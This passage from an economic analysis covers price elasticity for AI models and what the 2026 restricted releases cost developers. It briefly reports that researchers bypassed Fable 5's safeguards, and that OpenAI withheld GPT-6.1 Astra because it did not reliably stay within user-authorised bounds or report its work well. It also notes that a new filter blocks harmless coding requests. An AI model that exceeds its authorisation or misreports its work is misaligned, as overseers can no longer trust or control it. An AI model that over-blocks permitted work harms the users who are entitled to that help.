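Lisk's more reliable result is that a price rise for one group of models increases usage of another group about 15 times as much when both are open or both are closed as when one is open and the other is closed. A developer that raised the price of a closed model would therefore lose customers mainly to other closed models. Even between groups of the same type, though, a 10% price rise for one group increases usage of another by only about 1.3% on average.

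Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied how customers switched between models when new ones came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while usage of rival models did not obviously change. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became very popular without noticeably reducing usage of other models, so it probably attracted new uses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also continued to be used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per input token and scored higher on a coding test (72.9% against 60.4%). Fradkin suggests that customers may value something the tests miss, or may stay because of habit, branding or connections to coding tools.

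This pattern would help a developer that restricts only its newest model. If most customers of a new Claude model came from the previous one, many might go back to it when the new one is restricted, and Anthropic would keep their business. But customers may not go back as readily as they upgraded, because a restriction gives them a reason to consider other developers' models.

Many customers already have an alternative set up. Fradkin found that users of two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, relied mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and others. According to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), 52% of the American businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic now pay both. Ramp concludes that customers can switch at very little cost.

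On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues found that most of these firms still gave one model over 90% of their usage, and interpreted this as experimentation. A firm that has tested a second model can switch to it faster if the first becomes expensive, so the firm elasticity could be higher after a large price rise than it appears in ordinary months.

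### What happened when OpenAI cut its prices

OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 were close to an experiment. On 27 July the company halved the OpenRouter price of two new models, the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Three days later it also cut its list prices, by 20% for Terra and roughly 80% for Luna, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports. Together the cuts made Terra 60% cheaper and Luna 90% cheaper on OpenRouter until the discount there ended on 14 August. The price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, did not change during those weeks.

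OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that average daily usage of Terra rose to 5.6 times its previous level, and of Luna to 13.8 times. Usage of Sol rose to only 1.1 times. OpenRouter does not calculate elasticities, but they follow from

ε = ln(new volume / old volume) / ln(old price / new price)

This gives ln 5.6 / ln 2.5, or about 1.9, for Terra and ln 13.8 / ln 10, or about 1.1, for Luna. Subtracting the growth Sol had without a discount lowers Terra's figure to 1.8 and barely changes Luna's.

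Both figures probably overstate how customers would respond to a permanent change. The extra half-price offer applied only on OpenRouter, so some customers may have moved existing work there from OpenAI's own service. Customers also had a reason to do work early, before the discount ended. All three models were less than three weeks old when the discount started, and usage of new models often grows quickly anyway. Comparing against Sol accounts for that growth well only if usage of cheap and expensive models grows at the same rate after release.

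#### How much came from rivals

OpenAI's Terra and Luna rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Other developers lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from competitors. This is the best evidence that firm elasticity is well above market elasticity, because if every developer had cut its prices by the same amount, none could have taken share from the others.

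However, a developer can lose share without losing sales. Most rivals' token volumes rose a little during the discount, though Anthropic's did not. Some of the extra OpenAI usage must therefore have been new rather than taken from rivals. Demirer and colleagues describe a similar case from August 2025, when xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1 and made it free in one popular coding app. The model took a huge share of OpenRouter's usage within a week, but usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading coding model, continued on its earlier trend.

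#### When the discount ended

The end of the discount doubled both prices, which is closer to what a volume limit would do. With an elasticity of 1.1, usage would have fallen by about 53%. Instead, customers used 38% more Terra and Luna tokens per day over the next six days than during the discount.

The price may still have had an effect. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discount, only about 32% used either model afterwards, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. On X, OpenRouter attributed the higher total mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large users. Many small customers left when the price doubled, or had only been trying the models, while a few large ones were expanding for reasons possibly unrelated to the discount. Six days of data, with so few customers behind the total, are not enough to estimate an elasticity.

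The discount also shows why a developer can have an elasticity above 1 and still charge too little. Luna's revenue on OpenRouter rose by about 38%, while the number of tokens to serve rose almost fourteenfold. If serving cost 15% of the original price, OpenAI would have lost money on every token at the discounted price, which was 10% of the original. Returning to the original price would then have cut Luna's volume on OpenRouter by about 93% and raised its profit.

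### Business customers and slower responses

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. They see hundreds of prices side by side and can switch models with little technical work. A large company may have negotiated a price and promised a minimum spend, so it has less to gain by switching right away. It may also have to approve a new supplier first. Open-source models supplied about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025, but only 3.6% of the businesses that Ramp tracks used open-source or Chinese models in the summer of 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The first figure counts tokens and the second counts businesses, but the gap is so large that OpenRouter's customers and the businesses Ramp tracks probably choose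 models differently.

Ramp's data also cover the weeks after OpenAI's July cuts. Between 1 August and early September, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell by 38% for OpenAI, to 48 cents, and by 22% for Anthropic, to 90 cents. OpenAI's share of tokens grew. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", since it had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year. But he thought this advantage was shrinking.

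The top 1% of businesses, which provide about 80% of the two companies' enterprise revenue, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, even as average prices fell. If the prices they paid fell by 22% to 38%, their token usage rose by roughly 15% to 45%, implying an elasticity of about 0.6 to 0.8. This is only a rough estimate. Average prices fell partly because businesses moved to cheaper models, and some employers had begun steering staff away from the most expensive ones to save money. Usage might have risen more if companies had not been trying to control their budgets.

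OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July. Almost all of that growth came before OpenAI cut its list prices on 30 July. Subscription prices stayed the same, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, but Terra and Luna began to use fewer of a subscriber's credits. Subscribers may therefore use more tokens without paying OpenAI more.

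Customers respond more strongly to price when they have time to adjust. A company may need a year to build a product that takes advantage of a lower price, or months to rebuild its software around another model after a price rise. Demirer and colleagues note that AI usage has grown enormously as prices have fallen from year to year, even though daily price changes have little effect. Better models and wider awareness of AI also contributed to that growth, so dividing the growth in usage by the fall in price would not give a long-run elasticity. The short-run estimates are suitable for a limit that lasts a few weeks, but they probably understate how many customers the developer would lose from the same price rise if the limit lasted two years.

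### Checking an elasticity against the profit margin

A developer's margin can be used to test these estimates without customer data, because a seller that charges a single price profits most when its margin is 1/ε. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) gives the same kind of relation between markup and elasticity for firms that each sell one product and can set its price freely. The table applies the rule to each estimate.

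| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Most profitable margin |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of different models | 0.05 to 0.07 | No such margin |
| Heaviest business spenders, August 2026 | About 0.6 to 0.8 | No such margin |
| Groups of one developer's models | 0.78 or 1.10 | None, or 91% |
| Hosts of the same open-source model | 1.11 | 90% |
| Luna discount | About 1.1 | 88% |
| Terra discount | About 1.9 | 53% |

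If Anthropic had been maximising its current profit, its estimated margins of 85% after serving costs and 66% after partner fees and marketing would imply an elasticity between 1.2 and 1.5. That range is above most short-run estimates but below the figure for Terra.

Margins of 85% and 91% correspond to very different prices. With a serving cost of $6 per million tokens, the most profitable price is $66 if ε is 1.1, $40 if it is 1.18 and $18 if it is 1.5. An error of less than 0.1 in the elasticity can change the best price by more than half. No study of AI customers is nearly that precise, so a developer can't use these estimates to set its price. The rule is more useful for estimating elasticity from margins, because a fairly wide range of margins gives a narrow range of elasticities.

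Developers may also price below the level that maximises current profit. Lisk suggests this could explain an elasticity below 1, since a lab might accept less profit now to attract users, collect data and get built into its customers' software. The margin would then be smaller than 1/ε, and the true short-run elasticity at Anthropic's prices would be lower than the 1.2 to 1.5 that its margins imply. A developer that plans several years ahead would also set its price by the long-run response, which is larger than the response measured over days or weeks.

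Costs can also explain part of the gap. If the last tokens sold ran on chips rented at twice the usual price, the margin on them would be 70% instead of 85%, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.4. Fees to cloud companies also lower the margin on sales made through them.

Selling several models has the opposite effect. Some customers who leave Fable move to a cheaper Claude model, so Anthropic can choose a higher margin on Fable than Fable's own elasticity would suggest. If Fable's elasticity were 1.9, for example, the most profitable margin could be well above 53%. This may be why the discount on Terra, one of several OpenAI models, suggests a stronger response to price than Anthropic's company-wide margin does.

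### What the estimates imply for a volume limit

The more credible estimates and Anthropic's margins imply a firm elasticity between about 1.1 and 2 at current prices. This range matches the constant-elasticity rows for 1.1, 1.5 and 2 in the earlier table of losses. In those rows, a developer that raises its price enough to cut volume by 10% loses at most 0.3% of its profit, and one that halves its volume loses between 2% and 9%. The row for an elasticity of 4 assumes a 25% margin, far below Anthropic's, but it could become relevant if a limit lasted long enough for customers to move elsewhere.

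But a straight demand line with the same elasticity at today's price gives larger losses. The evidence therefore suggests that raising the price to cut volume slightly loses little profit, about 1% or less for a 10% cut. For a 50% cut, the loss could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 25%, even assuming rivals keep their prices and volumes unchanged.

None of these studies includes a price rise large enough to test a 90% cut in volume. The Luna discount was a tenfold price change, but the price fell. If the effect were the same in reverse, a tenfold price rise would remove 93% of the volume, as a constant elasticity of 1.1 predicts. But two prices aren't enough to show how demand changes between them, and customers who came for a very cheap model may differ from those who already pay for an expensive one.

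A price increase at Google may soon provide better evidence. Willison reports that the company scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, to double on 1 December 2026. Customers knew the date in advance and could have moved work into November, so the drop in usage in early December would exaggerate the lasting effect. Even without this distortion, the evidence would cover only moderately deep cuts in volume, since doubling the price reduces sales by about 53% if elasticity is 1.1 and by 75% if it is 2.

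## What the restricted releases of 2026 cost

In each of four restricted releases in 2026, most customers had to do without one of the most capable AI models of the time for two to nine weeks. These releases come closer to a test of what a developer loses by withholding a whole model than studies of price changes do. Those studies can't show the loss because the customers a developer turns away leave no sales to measure.

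| Model | Who decided | Restricted period | Who had access | What other customers could buy from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April to 9 June | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Claude Opus models |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | 12 June to 1 July | Nobody at first; over 100 US organisations from 26 June (Mythos 5 only) | Opus 4.8 and other Claude models |
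| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | 26 June to 9 July | About 20 organisations | GPT-5.5 and older models |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September to mid-October | Vetted security partners and some testers | Older Gemini models |

No developer has said how much revenue or profit its restriction cost. Losses from voluntary limits are also hard to compare with losses from government limits, because a developer has much less control under a government order. When it sets its own limit, it can choose the timing and the customers, and can end the limit if it becomes too expensive.

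### Limits that developers chose

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to release it generally, but let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations use it for defensive security work. On 2 June it gave access to another 150 organisations from 15 countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters on requests, to everyone.

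Anthropic set a high price for the restricted model, as in the single-seller formulas. It charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. But it also gave participants up to $100 million in free usage, which it expected to cover much of their use during the preview, so it probably lost money on this model alone during the restriction. The loss would have been small, because at the company's average margin, usage with a list price of $100 million costs about $15 million to serve, although a model this large might cost more.

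Anthropic may have gained customers from the publicity. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, describes the project as good brand-building that "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Insurance Journal reports that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity had attracted new business customers. If those companies bought Opus, the restricted model raised revenue even though it was not on general sale.

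The publicity also hurt Anthropic politically. US officials grew more worried about AI after the company's warnings about Mythos, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Dario Amodei had come to Washington and more or less announced that he had built a cyber weapon. If this worry helped cause the government's order against Fable 5 in June, some of the sales lost then were a delayed cost of the April restriction.

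Safety may not have been the only reason for the restriction. Richard Whaling of the cybersecurity start-up Charlemagne Labs told Nolan that Anthropic probably lacked the chips to serve Mythos at scale. Fable 5, the public version, cost $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. That price is consistent with his explanation, since models of this class may have become much cheaper to run in the meantime. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Both explanations could be true, and to the extent that Whaling is right, the safety limit cost Anthropic less profit than it appears to have.

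Google's restriction was shorter. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon through Fairwind, a programme that vets cybersecurity organisations, and gave no date for a public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the decision as a safety measure. Two weeks later, Google released the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

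Google was in a worse position to hold back a model than Anthropic had been in April. It had just cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro after months of delays, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Customers who wanted a stronger model than Google's older ones could go to Anthropic, which had released Opus 5.5 the week before. But Google was selling Argon at half price until the end of November, so each sale it missed in those two weeks would have earned less than one made after the discount ended.

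If a new model's premium halves every 13 weeks, as in the earlier example, Anthropic would lose 38% of the premium profit by going nine weeks without a public Mythos-class model, and Google would lose 10% over its two weeks. Anthropic's figure is probably too high, because customers who couldn't get Mythos may not have had an equally good alternative. OpenAI was reportedly planning a similar restricted rollout for its own cybersecurity product in April.

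OpenAI decided on 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do, or report its work to them well enough. These faults would also make the model less useful to customers, especially companies that let it work unsupervised, so OpenAI might have delayed it for commercial reasons alone. The profit OpenAI gave up for safety was therefore less than a fault-free Astra would have earned.

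### Limits that came from the US government

The US government's order arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. According to the statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but did not affect the company's other models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

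The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other developers, and says they could find the same flaws. The company did not choose this limit, since Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

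On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had some costs beyond the missed sales. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) says the company reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic planned to charge subscribers separately for the model a week after it came back, but extended their full access to 12 July in response to complaints. The new filter that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government could be a longer-lasting cost than either of these. In over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which many of Anthropic's customers pay for.

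OraCore's *Anthropic's Fable 5 ban hits AI investors* (2026) lists a much larger potential loss, up to $5 billion in sales, without giving a source. The figure appears beside figures for defence revenue at risk, so it probably concerns Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude.

In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may suffer "material revenue losses" from those events. About the June order, however, the company warns mainly that something similar could happen again and damage its reputation.

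On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave access only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. An executive order earlier that month had set up a framework for the government to examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Taking part was officially voluntary, but the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

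OpenAI said it was complying because this looked like the best route to a broad release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, did not cross its risk threshold. But it also gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so it might have started with a small group anyway. All three versions went on general sale on 9 July.

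The 13-day preview would have cost OpenAI about 9% of the premium profit if the premium halved every 13 weeks. The real loss may well have been smaller, because OpenAI had announced the models and their prices, and some customers could postpone a job for two weeks and then buy just as much. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives the prices for Sol as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

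The two government limits also overlapped between 26 June and 1 July, when most customers could buy neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. During that period, neither developer could use its newest model to win customers the other had turned away, much as in the earlier examples where every developer cuts volume. This protection was uneven because, once Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had about eight days to sell it before GPT-5.6 became generally available.

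### Why revenue growth does not show that a limit was free

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly during the restrictions. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, up from $4.7 billion in the previous three months, according to *Anthropic AI Firm Builds Case For IPO* (2026). The Next Web reports that run-rate revenue rose from about $30 billion in early April, when the company announced Mythos Preview, to above $47 billion by the time it released Fable 5. In late May, with Mythos still restricted, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from about $380 billion in its previous funding round.

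The cost of withholding the model is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned in the same months without the limit, and nobody can observe the second figure. A company whose revenue more than doubles in a quarter could have lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales without any visible dip, so the lack of a dip doesn't show that withholding the model cost nothing.

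By a rough calculation, the Mythos restriction could have cost Anthropic about $440 million in revenue without anyone noticing. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $8 billion over the nine weeks of the restriction. Fable 5 later reached 11% of business customers' spending on Anthropic, according to Ramp. The estimate assumes that a public Mythos-class model would have taken the same share from 7 April, and that half of that would have replaced spending on other Claude models.

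The same method applies to the June suspension. Over its 18 full days, 11% of Anthropic's revenue would be about $250 million. If every affected customer had switched to Opus 4.8 and used the same number of tokens at half the price, the company would have lost half of that, or about $125 million.

Together, these two losses would be 5% of the quarter's revenue. Without them, quarterly growth would have been about 157% instead of 145%, a difference too small for any outside forecast to reveal. The calculation leaves out customers who left for a rival and stayed there. But it may overstate what a new model would have sold in its first weeks, because Fable took two months to reach its 11% share. It also assumes Anthropic had enough chips. If the company was short, it could use the chips freed from the restricted model to serve Opus, which would reduce the loss further.

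Customers could also buy new models during the restriction, because Anthropic released two new versions of Opus. Its next-best model was Opus 4.6 when it announced Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 by the time it released Fable 5. Some of the growth in those nine weeks probably came from these releases, so a limit that covered every new model would have been a much harder test of the company's growth.

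The third quarter shows why growth is a poor measure of the cost. Fable 5 was on general sale for almost the whole quarter, yet revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). Growth alone would suggest that releasing the model hurt the company. But part of the slowdown came from measuring growth against a larger base, since revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic first told investors third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, then raised the figure to $16.96 billion in its amended prospectus.

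The suspension could also have slowed growth if it left customers less willing to depend on a model the government might switch off. But thezvi lists several other causes of the slowdown, including problems with how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and Ramp's July figures show little sign that customers left in large numbers.

Operating profit is no easier to interpret, because large computing costs would obscure the effect of an 18-day suspension. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss in the third, but its $5 billion of short-term computing was a main cause of that loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Digitec presumes that temporary discounts on SpaceX's computing had also run out.

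Between 26 and 30 June, some American organisations had Mythos 5 back while foreign partners were still waiting. Anthropic could learn more from its own records by comparing how the two groups' spending on all Claude models changed. The answer would be rough, because the groups differ in other ways and the gap lasted only a few days. Daily usage on OpenRouter could show whether people who lost Fable 5 moved to Opus or to a rival, much as it showed where OpenAI's gains came from during the July discount.

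### What forecasters expected the suspension to cost

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives the most detailed outside estimate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had predicted Anthropic's finances before the order and forecast them again on 18 June, while the models were still suspended. Its figures are therefore forecasts, not measured losses. Ranges in brackets are 80% intervals, so FutureSearch saw a one-in-ten chance of a result below the lower figure.

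| Forecast | Before the suspension | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, May 2027 | $93 billion ($58 billion to $145 billion) | $93 billion ($58 billion to $149 billion) |
| Company value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion ($750 billion to $1.6 trillion) | $1.09 trillion ($627 billion to $1.84 trillion) |
| Chance of listing by 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |

FutureSearch barely changed its revenue forecast, although it saw a 15% chance that no Mythos-class model would be on sale in May 2027. In that case, it expected Anthropic's best available model to sell for $25 per million output tokens instead of $50. FutureSearch in effect treated the strongest model as a small part of the business. One reason it gave was that Claude Code, which it called Anthropic's fastest-growing line, ran on Opus and Sonnet models that the order did not affect.

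The low-end valuation fell by $123 billion, or 16%. That drop is not the cost of the suspension, even as a forecast, because it describes an unlucky outcome and the high end of the range rose by $240 billion at the same time. FutureSearch attributes the lower bottom end to the order, and the higher median to SpaceX's successful stock market listing, which made investors more optimistic about large AI companies.

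The forecast's explanation is that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and that the extra scrutiny might delay the share sale. Lost sales have little to do with it. A voluntary limit would not create this risk in the same way, because the developer could lift it. Investors might still value a company less if it seemed likely to restrict its best models often, but the forecast doesn't measure that.

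After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch reran the valuation forecast. The low end rose to about $720 billion, recovering three quarters of its loss, and the median stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to remain because the order had set a precedent. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast made during the suspension, so the feared delay did not happen.

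### Sums that Anthropic says it gave up

Anthropic has estimated the revenue it could lose from one limit, which covered certain customers and not a particular model. In September 2025 it barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, including China. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule could reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and accepted that rivals might win the business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

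In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic cuts off CCP-linked firms from Claude AI*. In later remarks quoted by TweakTown, he said this was a significant fraction of the company's revenue at the time and that nobody had told Anthropic to do it.

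A loss of $200 million to $500 million a year would be 4% to 11% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was about $4.6 billion. But neither statement gives the period the loss covers, and Anthropic has not published the calculation. Amodei used the figure to show that Anthropic acts on its principles, so he had a reason to prefer a large number. The executive's estimate was a prediction made before the rule took effect.

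Even so, the case illustrates an expensive way to limit volume. Anthropic cut off customers based on who owned them, regardless of what they would have paid, and had no reason to raise its price for the rest. Within hours of the news, the Chinese developer Zhipu offered a kit for moving from Claude to its own cheaper model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Under these conditions, a developer loses roughly the same share of its profit as of its volume. If the barred firms had provided $300 million of the $4.6 billion, and their business was as profitable as the rest, Anthropic would have lost about 6.5% of its profit before fixed costs. A monopolist facing linear demand could cut the same volume by raising its price and lose only 0.4%.

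Anthropic may be giving up more revenue by trying to limit how much other developers train their models on Claude's answers, but Asianet Newsable notes that the amended prospectus gives no further detail on how this affects revenue. Customers who break Anthropic's terms of service account for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. If Anthropic removed them all and none came back under other names, it could lose several times as much revenue as it did by barring Chinese-owned firms. Accepting that loss would partly protect its own business, because a rival trained on Claude's answers could later take other customers.

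### What Anthropic told investors about safety and sales

Anthropic doesn't say in its prospectus what it has lost by withholding models, but it explains why withholding them could be expensive. In passages quoted by Wang and Soni, it says that usage, and therefore revenue, depends on new models, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. CBS News reports that the company also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. A developer in that position would have to slow its releases or accept more risk.

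According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee it will correctly identify the abilities it ought to restrict. It might release a dangerous model, which could cause an accident, or restrict a harmless one, which would needlessly give up profit. Revenue figures alone would not reveal the second mistake.

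Anthropic writes in its prospectus that it believes the market will reward safe and reliable AI, but also that the returns on its safety work are unclear. It describes this work as resource-intensive and says the work competes with computing and staff for limited funds. In the month before Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. To release the model safely, it also gave up whatever those people would otherwise have produced, which a comparison of sales would not include.
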